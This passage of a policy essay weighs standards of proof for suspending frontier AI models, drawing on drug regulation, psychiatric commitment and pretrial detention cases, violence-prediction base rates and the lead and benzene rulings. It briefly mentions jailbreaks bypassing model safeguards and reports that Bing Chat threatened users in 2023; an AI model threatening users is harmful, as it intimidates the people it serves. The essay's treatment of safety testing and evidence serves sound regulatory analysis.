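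When *q* is large, a demanding standard can keep in use a model that, under the formula, should be suspended. With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a law that required a preponderance of the evidence would do this at every level of confidence between 16% and 50%. A legislature might accept this because officials can often check the facts. Requiring them to show that a bypass works gives them a reason to test it, and a judge can examine the test. They could suspend almost any model if they only had to describe a terrible outcome and call it possible. This argument for a high standard is much weaker when the danger is immediate and the test takes three weeks.

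### More proof for longer orders

The usual solution is graduated proof, in which a law requires stronger evidence for a long order than for a brief one. For example, a legislature could require reasonable suspicion before officials demand access to test a model, probable cause for a suspension of a few weeks, a preponderance of the evidence for several months, and clear and convincing evidence for a permanent ban. The FRONTIER Act's two stages, outlined in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), partly follow this pattern, but the bill specifies no higher standard of proof for the second stage.

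A 45-day suspension costs less than a year-long one, but it also prevents less harm because it covers fewer days on which an attack could happen. If the cost and the risk both grew in proportion to time, the break-even point would be the same for both orders, so the shorter one would need just as much proof.

A short suspension of a model is often easier to justify than a long one on the same evidence. The cost can grow faster than the length of the suspension, because many businesses can wait six weeks for a model to return but will have rebuilt their software around a competitor after a year. The risk may also be concentrated at the start, when people are sharing a new jailbreak and the developer hasn't yet blocked it.

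A better reason for graduated proof is that officials can gather evidence during the brief order. Suppose an official is 30% sure that a bypass works, and a working bypass would mean a 5% chance of catastrophe. That is enough to suspend the model. Testers then try the bypass with a method that would detect a working one 90% of the time, and it fails. The official's confidence should fall to about 4%, well below the 16% needed. If the bypass works in the tests, the official can probably meet a much higher standard. An official who still has only the original suspicion after six weeks of good testing therefore has much less reason to act, and a higher standard for the long order would end the suspension.

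This works only if someone does the tests, preferably someone other than the official who issued the order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the White House's voluntary testing programme because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard for advanced models and decides which models meet it. The Federation recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors while leaving the final decision to government agencies. As the Federation concedes, this would take more time and money, but a brief order could provide the time.

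### What the law on medicines does differently

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must justify suspending a model. For new drugs, American law instead puts the burden on the manufacturer, which must supply tests showing that a drug is safe and effective and get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone sells it. If the tests are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the FDA doesn't need to show that it would hurt anyone.

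In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. She thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. Nobody knew about this danger when the application arrived, so if the law had required Kelsey to prove it before she could block the drug, thalidomide would have gone on sale.

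Her case also shows how much the default matters. At the time, an application took effect automatically unless the agency objected within a fixed period, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. Congress changed this in 1962, and a drug now needs the agency's active approval. This rule also does harm, because some patients die while a useful drug is still in trials, but they are harder to identify than people injured by a bad drug.

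An AI developer can't test for a rare catastrophe the way drug companies test for common harms, by giving a medicine to thousands of volunteers. As a rule of thumb, if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/*n*. To show from experience alone that a model's annual chance of catastrophe is below 0.8%, its developer would need about 375 years of use without one. People also use a general-purpose model for whatever they like, while a medicine has a stated purpose and dose.

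A law that required developers to prove safety would therefore have to accept less direct evidence. A developer might show that skilled attackers failed to get weapons advice from the model, then use that result in a safety case, a structured argument that the overall risk is low. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind such arguments, for example that the testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, the results show little about the model beyond how it did on those tests.

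### Who has the evidence

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should bear the burden of proof because they should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. It borrows this reasoning from Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented when the International Court of Justice refused to reopen New Zealand's case against French nuclear testing. He pointed out that the party causing a danger may hold much of the information about it. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) similarly asks regulators to presume that developers are breaking the law until they prove otherwise, because civil society often lacks the money, time, expertise and data to prove a violation. That paper covers privacy and discrimination as well as safety.

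This argument clearly supports making developers hand over what they know, but it less clearly supports ruling against them whenever the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the decision-maker, and a law can assign them to different parties. The developer might have to supply test results and access to the model, while the government still has to persuade a judge that the model is dangerous. If the developer refused, the judge could assume that the missing results were bad.

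The government holds some of the evidence. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular group is trying to make a pathogen, and weapons scientists may recognize a dangerous step that the developer's staff would miss. No company can prove that terrorists have no interest in its product. It makes more sense for the developer to prove what the model does and how well the safeguards work, and for the government to prove who might misuse it.

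The burden of proof also affects what developers write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a lawyers' guide warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help an opponent in court. A developer that fears its records may keep fewer, making the government's case harder to prove. A developer that must prove safety has to create records, but it will emphasize the reassuring ones. Requiring documentation regardless of who has the burden would reduce both problems. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests risk reports detailed enough for a reader with only public information to reach a similar conclusion about the overall risk. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in these rules, but a report of that quality would help the government more than the company if the model were dangerous.

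### Before and after release

When the evidence doesn't settle the question, the best default depends partly on whether the model is already in use. Before release, no hospital relies on it, so a delay usually costs less than a later suspension. If a delay costs $200 million and removes half the risk of a $500 billion loss, it breaks even when the chance of that loss is 0.08%, a tenth of the figure for the $2 billion suspension.

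The timing of an order matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An order to the developer could remove nearly all of such a model's risk before release, but it removes very little once thousands of people have copies. The case for placing the burden of proof on the developer is strongest when it plans to publish a model's weights, because a mistake may be impossible to undo.

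But a rule that applied to every release would also delay harmless ones, and the harm from those delays would count toward the total. A minor update to a model that people have used safely for a year shouldn't need the same proof as a model with new abilities in biology. The formula therefore favours requiring developers to prove safety before they release significant new abilities, and requiring the government to prove danger before it withdraws a widely used model. A developer that concealed test results shouldn't benefit from the second rule, because the concealment may be the only reason the public came to depend on the model.

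### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Politicians and researchers had a version of this argument over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and others had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

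Casper and colleagues object that a high standard of proof can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence it requires. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it began threatening users in 2023 but never published a report explaining the problem. Researchers also find it easier to measure a model's score on a test than its effects on society, and many of them have received money from the industry. Even a good safety record can mislead, since the space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it exploded.

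The formula supports them on the last point. A model with a 0.8% annual chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 98% chance of causing none in three years. The lack of past disasters is therefore very weak evidence about whether *p* is above the break-even point. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, accepts that evidence includes modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

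Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, and they don't argue that officials should suspend models on weak evidence. For process rules, they think limited understanding is a reason to act. Their 15 proposals include model registration for advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

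A suspension is a substantive measure, so their argument supports the rules that would produce evidence for a finding more strongly than it supports the finding itself. The formula shows why the two should be treated differently. A reporting rule that costs $2 million and removes 1% of the risk of a $500 billion catastrophe breaks even if the probability of that catastrophe, *p*, is 0.04%. The rule may also help officials estimate *p* for later decisions, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

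Bommasani and his co-authors moved closer to this position in 2025. They warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay regulation, and proposed that governments generate evidence through testing before release, disclosure by large developers, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. They also recommended "if-then" protocols, in which people agree on how to respond to evidence before it appears. Someone who thinks a model will never help an amateur make a virus can still agree to restrict one that does. For an official finding, such an agreement would settle much of the argument about *t*, the required level of risk, before anyone knew which company the finding would hurt.

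The main remaining dispute is how to treat costly measures while the evidence is incomplete. Casper and colleagues draw on the history of tobacco and climate change, where industries called for more research although the danger was real. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be dishonest. They are less useful for deciding what to do about AI because they include no false alarms, and people who rightly doubted false alarms also asked for more evidence.

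Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. The complaint was fair, and the 2025 article lists such ties. These ties are a reason for officials to check an expert's claims about *p* against independent tests, though neither the ties nor their disclosure changes the value of *p*.

### Arguments against precaution

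When nobody can assign probabilities, some writers recommend "maximin", which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues that maximin supports precautionary regulation of AI, because the technology poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are hard to quantify. The European precautionary principle is milder, since it requires a scientific basis for the risk and a proportionate response.

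In *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that Knightian uncertainty is real and may apply to AI, but he warns that avoiding the worst case, as maximin requires, can impose heavy costs, sacrifice large benefits or create new dangers. For example, a suspended model might have helped scientists stop the next pandemic. If a pandemic is the worst outcome both of suspending the model and of not suspending it, maximin no longer gives a clear answer.

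Maximin drops *p* from the formula and compares only the worst possible losses, so it would not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 billion. Sunstein's objection is convincing against a rule that extreme, but it has much less force against an official who has good reason to think *p* is above 0.8%, even if the official can't estimate it precisely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues also quote, go further and say estimating the probability of risk from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction against. They are right to distrust a figure such as 0.83%. Yet an official who leaves a model in use has also judged the risk, even if only as too small to justify withdrawing the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a better reason to make officials prove specific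 facts about a model than to make them wait for a catastrophe.

The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep existing rules until they understand the "marginal risk" of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of older computer systems. The formula also counts only the added danger, because a suspension can't remove a risk that would exist anyway. But governments can understand the marginal risk before anyone dies, because researchers can compare how far volunteers get on a harmless laboratory task with the model and with an ordinary search engine.

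*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) argues that precautionary frameworks, which regulators designed for an earlier kind of AI, suit modern language models poorly. It supports rules for specific applications instead. Such rules can achieve more at lower cost: if companies that sell synthetic DNA refuse dangerous orders, a model's advice on making a virus becomes less useful, which lowers *p* without restricting access to the model. These rules help less when an attacker needs no regulated product, as in many cyberattacks, or when a model acts outside its developer's control.

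## How courts find that a person is dangerous

American courts have long restrained people for what they might do. A judge can commit a psychiatric patient to a hospital, jail a defendant before trial or order the removal of someone's guns, based partly on a prediction of violence. Constitutional rulings set minimum standards of proof, and researchers have followed thousands of people to see how often such predictions are correct.

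### Commitment to a psychiatric hospital

In December 1975, Texas police arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother. He had been in state mental hospitals many times, and she asked a court to commit him indefinitely. At the trial, two psychiatrists testified that he had schizophrenia and was probably dangerous to himself and others. Addington accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The judge told the jury to require "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him.

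The Texas Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. It doubted that the state could prove future danger beyond a reasonable doubt, and it pointed out that a patient, unlike a prisoner, had a right to treatment, regular reviews and release once he stopped being dangerous. It rejected the intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, because Texas judges could instruct juries on only the other two.

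Addington wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court had already required it in delinquency cases against children, even though states called those cases civil. He argued that a patient facing indefinite confinement deserved the same protection.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions. The preponderance standard divides the risk of a mistake roughly equally between the two sides, which suits a dispute over money. But the Court thought a wrongful commitment could harm the patient far more than a wrongful release could harm the state. It also worried that a jury might commit someone for a few odd acts, since everyone behaves oddly at times.

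The Court had several reasons for not requiring the criminal standard. Commitment isn't a punishment, and doctors and relatives who keep seeing the patient can correct a mistake. Release may also leave a very ill person without care. Above all, a criminal trial deals with "specific, knowable facts", while a patient's dangerousness depends on how experts interpret the facts. Given "the lack of certainty and the fallibility of psychiatric diagnosis", the Court doubted that a state could ever meet the criminal standard. It therefore required clear and convincing evidence, which 20 states already used, and let states set a higher standard.

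The unreliability of experts justifies asking for less proof only if failing to commit an ill person also does serious harm, as the Court believed. *Clear but Unconvincing* argues that the Court should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the lower standard damages patients' health and public safety. The Court knew of no study comparing how juries apply the three standards, and it admitted that analysing how jurors understand them might be largely an academic exercise.

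Four years later, in *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted proof by a preponderance of the evidence for people acquitted by reason of insanity. A court had already found beyond a reasonable doubt that these people had committed a criminal act, and the justices treated that finding as evidence of danger, so proof of past harm can make up for weaker proof of future danger.

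### Detention before trial

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal law that lets a judge jail defendants before trial because they are dangerous. Prosecutors must first show probable cause to believe that the defendant committed one of the serious crimes listed in the law. They must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably assure other people's safety. The defendant can have a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The judge must give written reasons, and the defendant can appeal immediately.

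Under this test, a judge can't jail a defendant for being dangerous if house arrest would keep the public reasonably safe. In Anthony Salerno's case, prosecutors used wiretaps and two witnesses to argue that he ran the Genovese crime family. The trial judge concluded that such a group would carry on its business, including murder, if he went home.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the law let the government jail legally innocent people for crimes they had not yet committed. The majority had classified the detention as regulation, not punishment. Marshall wrote that the same reasoning would let Congress impose a night-time curfew on all unemployed people if it found that they commit much of the country's violent crime.

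Marshall also noted that prosecutors had agreed to release Salerno's co-defendant, Vincent Cafaro, after he became an informant, yet kept defending the order to detain Cafaro. The officials' conduct was evidence against their finding, as it was when the Pentagon continued to negotiate with Anthropic.

### Orders to remove guns

About 20 states have "red flag" laws, under which a judge can order the removal of guns from someone who seems likely to shoot himself or others. The judge can issue an emergency order without hearing from the gun owner, then hold a hearing on a longer one. These laws often require stronger proof for the longer order than for the emergency one. New York and Washington State both do this, but they set different standards for the longer order.

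| | Emergency order | Order after a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Probable cause to believe that the person is likely to cause serious harm | Clear and convincing evidence; lasts up to a year |
| Washington | Reasonable cause to believe that the person poses a significant danger in the near future | Preponderance of the evidence; lasts a year |

A judge who is 60% sure that a gun owner meets the state's definition of danger could therefore remove his guns for a year in Washington but not in New York. *Addington* doesn't settle which state is right, because it concerned the loss of a person's freedom, not his property.

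In both states a judge issues even the emergency order, and can do so on the day someone requests it. This weakens the argument that courts are too slow and officials must therefore be able to suspend an AI model without one. But a judge would need more time to understand a report on how a model's safeguards failed than to understand a threatening text message, and might need an independent expert to explain the report.

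### The prediction in Barefoot's case

Texas has used predictions of violence to decide whether to sentence someone to death. After a jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer in 1978, it had to decide whether there was "a probability" that he would commit more violence and remain a threat to society. Prosecutors had to prove this probability beyond a reasonable doubt, but the law did not specify how high it had to be. The American definition of catastrophic risk has the same gap.

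Prosecutors called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined Barefoot, and gave them a hypothetical description of a man with his history. That history included the murder, an escape from jail, and four earlier convictions for nonviolent drug and gun possession offences. One of the psychiatrists, James Grigson, testified that there was a "one hundred percent and absolute" chance of further violence. The jury deliberated for an hour, and its answers required a death sentence.

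In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Thomas Barefoot's death sentence by six votes to three, although the American Psychiatric Association had warned it that psychiatrists get about two out of three long-term predictions of violence wrong. The majority reasoned that if ordinary jurors may predict violence, it makes little sense to stop psychiatrists from giving an opinion. It added that a defendant could expose bad predictions by cross-examining the doctors and calling his own. Barefoot's lawyers had called no expert at his trial, and Texas law allowed poor defendants $500 for investigation and experts.

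Justice Harry Blackmun replied that jurors would find it hard to discount a medical specialist's testimony, and that psychiatrists had no special skill at predicting violence. He suggested that psychiatrists overpredict it partly because they fear being blamed if they release someone who then attacks. A doctor who confines a harmless person rarely faces a comparable scandal. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin et al., 2024) calls *Barefoot* the Court's most heavily criticized criminal procedure decision of modern times.

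The predictions could still be useful if the association's figure was right. If 1 in 10 comparable prisoners would be violent again, a psychiatrist who is right one time in three has picked out a group more than three times as likely to be violent as average. That could be a good reason to supervise those prisoners closely. But that accuracy is far below the certainty Grigson claimed, and he told the jury that only a "small minority group" of psychiatrists accepted the studies showing how unreliable such predictions were.

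### How often predictions come true

Courts seldom learn whether a prediction of violence was right, because the person they judged dangerous is usually locked up. The Supreme Court accidentally created an exception in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966). New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the "criminally insane" after his prison sentence expired in 1961, and the Court held that the state had denied him equal protection of the law. New York then had to transfer nearly 1,000 patients from its two hospitals of this kind to ordinary mental hospitals.

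*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports what had become of the patients four years later. About half were in ordinary mental hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. The patients had caused much less trouble than most people expected.

This doesn't prove that the other patients were harmless, since those still in hospital had fewer chances to attack strangers, and a patient could be violent without being sent back to a secure hospital. But the state had kept many people in secure hospitals who turned out not to need them, and it had no good way to identify the few who did. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) examined the 26 patients, out of 967, who went back. They tended to be younger and have worse criminal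 records, but no factor or combination of factors significantly distinguished them from the rest.

Later researchers measured violence more carefully. In *The accuracy of predictions of violence to others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed two groups of patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Clinicians had expected violence from one group but not the other, and the researchers matched the groups by age, race, sex and admission status. Of the patients expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of the others. The clinicians predicted violence better than chance for men but not for women, whose violence they badly underestimated.

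Clinicians using unaided judgment were thus wrong about nearly half of the patients they flagged and more than a third of those they didn't. Many hospitals now use structured tools instead. Some are actuarial, meaning they convert facts such as past violence into a score and a probability. Others give the clinician a fixed list of factors to consider but let her make the final judgment of low, moderate or high risk.

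Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined studies of nine such tools. The studies covered 24,847 people in 13 countries, of whom 23.7% offended during an average follow-up of just over four years. The tools for predicting violence gave these results, with moderate and high risk counted together as a warning:

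- they flagged 92% of the people who went on to be violent;
- they also flagged 64% of the people who did not;
- in the typical study, 41% of those flagged became violent;
- in the typical study, 91% of those rated low risk did not.

The tools are therefore much better at identifying low-risk people than at identifying people who will become violent. In the typical study, a hospital would have had to detain about two flagged people to prevent one from becoming violent, but it could have released about ten people rated low-risk before one became violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that decisions about detention or release should not rest on the tools alone. They also found that actuarial tools did no better than structured clinical judgment.

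The tools seem to have predicted violence better than the clinicians did. The odds of violence were about six times as high for people whom the tools flagged as for the others, but about twice as high for patients whom the clinicians flagged. More of the clinicians' warnings were correct (53%, against 41% for the tools), but violence was more common among the emergency patients, which makes any warning more likely to come true. Comparing odds removes this effect, but the comparison is still rough, because the studies covered different patients and periods, and because matching the emergency patients by age and sex removed two clues that clinicians might have used.

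Gardner, Lidz and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Clinical versus actuarial predictions of violence of patients with mental illnesses*, applying both methods to the same emergency patients over six months. The actuarial method produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer violent patients than the clinicians. The researchers tested it on past data, which tends to overstate a statistical method's accuracy, but they corrected for this. Structured tools may help beginners most. *The Relationship Between Level of Training and Accuracy of Violence Risk Assessment* found that less experienced clinicians were less accurate, and that a structured tool could bring trainee psychiatrists close to their seniors' accuracy.

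More recent reviews are less encouraging about the tools. Singh, Fazel and colleagues (2014), in *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk*, point out that studies often don't report how many people rated high risk were actually violent. A court can't translate a "high risk" label into a probability without that number. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed the evidence on people leaving secure hospitals. According to a summary from Palo Alto University, they found mixed evidence that the tools work, although services around the world use more than 400 of them.

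### Why a good test flags so many harmless people

The base rate is the share of a group that is actually dangerous. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are dangerous, and a test correctly flags 90% of them (45 people) but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 (95 people). Only 45 of the 140 people flagged, about 32%, are dangerous.

A judge who heard that the test was "90% accurate" might think it had nearly proved the case against anyone it flagged. In fact a flagged person is probably harmless. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous people whom the test catches and *f* the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

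*b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The table applies this formula to the 90% test and to the average performance of the violence tools. The first row uses a base rate of 32%, the median in the studies of those tools.

| Base rate | Flagged people who are dangerous: 90% test | Flagged people who are dangerous: violence tools |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 81% | 40% |
| 5% | 32% | 7% |
| 1% | 8% | 1.4% |
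| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

A tool that seems useful in a secure hospital could therefore be almost useless for screening the general public, even if its error rates were the same. For the same reason, an expert should give the court the base rate along with the test result.

A second test can help a great deal if it makes its mistakes independently of the first. An equally accurate one would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous people and 10 of the 95 harmless ones. About 81% of the people who failed both tests would be dangerous, roughly enough for clear and convincing evidence. But a second opinion adds little when two psychiatrists read the same misleading file, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

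### What carries over to AI models

A model has no liberty interest, so the main reason for the *Addington* standard doesn't apply to it. The developer stands to lose money, and the Court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough for ordinary disputes about money. The Constitution would probably allow Congress to set that standard for suspending a model, then. Congress might still choose a higher one to protect the model's users and guard against political misuse.

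The Court's point about psychiatric uncertainty applies only partly to AI models. If a law required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a model would cause a catastrophe, officials could almost never provide it. But whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent is much closer to the "specific, knowable facts" of a criminal trial.

A model is also much easier to examine than a person. Testers can ask it the same question 10,000 times, or change one word and ask again, without releasing it to the public, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient. A finding by experts who had never examined the model, as the doctors in *Barefoot* had never examined the defendant, would therefore be hard to defend unless the developer had refused them access. But repeating a test doesn't make the results independent, and if testers ask the wrong question, repeating it won't correct the error.

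Courts have to judge each patient separately, but a finding about one copy of an AI model can apply to every identical copy under the same safeguards. Copying also makes mistakes more harmful, since wrongly clearing one model could give millions of users access to the same dangerous ability.

The biggest difference with AI models is the lack of past cases. Researchers could count the mistakes made with violence prediction tools because they had data on 5,879 people who offended and nearly 19,000 who didn't. Nobody has a similar collection of models that did and didn't cause catastrophes, so officials can't calculate the base rate or how often a test would miss a model that goes on to cause one. They can still measure how well a test detects particular abilities, for example by giving some models a hidden weakness and seeing whether testers who don't know about it can find it.

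Officials also could not easily repeat the accidental experiment that followed *Baxstrom*. If they let several suspended models back into use, a year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the suspensions had been mistakes. The New York patients' four quiet years were strong evidence against the state's judgment, because many of them would have had to turn violent for it to be right.

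Officials who judge AI models probably also face the incentive Blackmun described, since they would get more blame for a disaster than for an unnecessary suspension. Researchers eventually exposed the overprediction of danger in patients by counting those who did no harm. For AI models, outsiders would have to check officials' specific claims instead, such as a claim that ordinary users could get past a safeguard.

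## How agencies find danger in substances, financial firms and power grids

American agencies also make findings of danger about substances and companies, such as a fuel additive or an insurer. No one's physical liberty is at stake, so the Constitution requires much less proof than it does for locking someone up, and the outcome depends mainly on how Congress worded the law and how judges read it. Four disputes between 1976 and 2026 show how widely the results can differ. Judges in the earliest let an agency act on incomplete evidence about a pollutant, while judges in the latest threw out an emergency order because the agency had shown only that something might go wrong.

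### Lead in petrol

American refiners had been adding lead to petrol since 1923 because it let engines run at higher compression and use fuel more efficiently. By the mid-1970s about 90% of the country's petrol contained it. Section 211 of the Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control or ban a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare".

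The additive's makers did not seriously dispute that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, that the body can absorb it from the air, or that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But the EPA could not easily show that lead from cars was making anyone ill. Most people took in more lead from food, and some children in old housing ate flakes of lead paint. Once in the blood, lead has the same effect whatever its source, so doctors can't separate one source's effect from another's. Researchers also had no unexposed group for comparison, and giving people large extra doses to study the effects would have been unethical.

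The agency concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous, so it looked at how much cars added to people's total exposure. In November 1973 it found that lead emissions from cars posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. It ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

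The Ethyl Corporation and other companies that made the additives or refined petrol sued. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for them, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the EPA's rules by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

Ethyl argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town and then leave it unscathed. He also compared the phrase with section 108 of the same act, which requires the EPA to find that a pollutant has an "adverse effect" on health. A finding under section 108 requires the states to take a long series of measures, so it made sense for Congress to require proof of actual harm there.

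Ethyl's fallback argument was that the harm must at least be probable. The court rejected this too, reasoning that danger depends on both probability and severity, and that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". If a 10% chance of poisoning 1,000 people is enough, so is a 1% chance of poisoning 10,000. In the break-even formula for suspending a model, *p* likewise falls as *L* rises, but the court didn't attach any numbers to its rule.

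Wright relied on a 1975 case about the Reserve Mining Company, which discharged asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Only an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" suggested that swallowing the waste caused cancer. Another appeals court considered this enough to find a danger because cancer is so serious, but it gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote. The EPA had likewise chosen to reduce lead gradually rather than ban it immediately.

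The majority also would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary, the science is unsettled, the rules protect public health and an expert administrator makes the decision. The EPA could rely on trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

The legislative history of section 211 supported the EPA's position. A House bill would have required the agency to make "specific findings" from medical and scientific evidence before acting, but Congress dropped that requirement. The court inferred that Congress saw endangerment as partly a policy judgment. Congress kept only one required finding. Before banning an additive, the EPA had to find that whatever replaced it would not be equally or more dangerous.

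Later evidence supported the EPA. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. In 1977 Congress rewrote the test to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, which made it clearer that the EPA did not have to wait for proof of harm.

### Benzene in the workplace

The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fared worse with benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. By statute, a workplace safety standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". For toxic substances, the Secretary of Labor must also use the "best available evidence" to choose the standard that, as far as feasible, best protects every worker from material harm over a working life.

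The existing limit was 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (10 ppm). OSHA had strong evidence of harm well above that level but very little at or below it. The only study to suggest a leukaemia risk at such low exposures came from Dow Chemical, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, against an expected 0.2. Dow's researchers did not think this proved a link. All three workers had probably handled other possible carcinogens, and no workers with much higher benzene exposure had died of leukaemia.

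OSHA relied instead on a general policy about cancer. It assumed that any amount of a carcinogen is dangerous unless someone proves a safe level exists, and that it must therefore set the lowest limit industry could meet. It had asked the public whether 1 ppm was achievable but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous. In February 1978 it reduced the limit to 1 ppm. It estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus roughly $200 million in the first year, to reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers.

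In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, but the five disagreed about why. Stevens (1980) wrote the plurality opinion, which had the most support among the five but not a majority of the Court. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean risk-free, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that benzene posed a significant risk at 10 ppm before it could lower the limit.

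Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk.

Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. If the chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is one in a billion, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that contains 2% benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person "might well" consider the risk significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and Stevens left OSHA to decide, at least initially, where to draw the line between them.

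OSHA might have won with its opponents' own evidence. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most 15 deaths, or a risk of 1 in 2,000 for each worker. This is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant, but many of the workers breathed much less than the legal limit of 10 ppm, so the risk at that limit would have been higher. OSHA, however, had rejected the estimate and insisted that it could not quantify the benefits of the new limit precisely.

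The plurality did not require OSHA to calculate an exact probability of harm or to support its finding with "anything approaching scientific certainty". OSHA could make cautious assumptions, and risk protecting workers too much rather than too little, if reputable scientists supported them. It could also set a looser limit, require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below it, and tighten the limit if the tests revealed a problem.

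Only three justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof, the two examples and these allowances. A fourth, Lewis Powell, agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk. The fifth, William Rehnquist, concurred only in the result. Even so, OSHA has since treated a one-in-a-thousand risk of death over a working life as clearly significant.

OSHA's rule also banned skin contact with benzene. Studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs benzene, and an expert testified, without contradiction, that a simple test would settle the question. The appeals court held that OSHA had to get that information before making industries change their methods. Stevens thought this may have been correct but did not decide the point, because OSHA had not found that skin contact posed a significant risk.

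Stevens also noted that Congress had refused to let the Secretary of Labor unilaterally shut down a plant that posed an imminent danger. The Secretary must ask a federal court to order the shutdown, as the Commerce Department would have to under Anthropic's draft bill.

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a case about cotton dust, the U.S. Supreme Court held that OSHA doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits once it has found a significant risk from a toxic substance. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm benzene limit again, this time with an estimate of the risk. The requirement to find a significant risk delayed the limit by nine years, and some workers may have developed leukaemia as a result.

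### MetLife and the financial system

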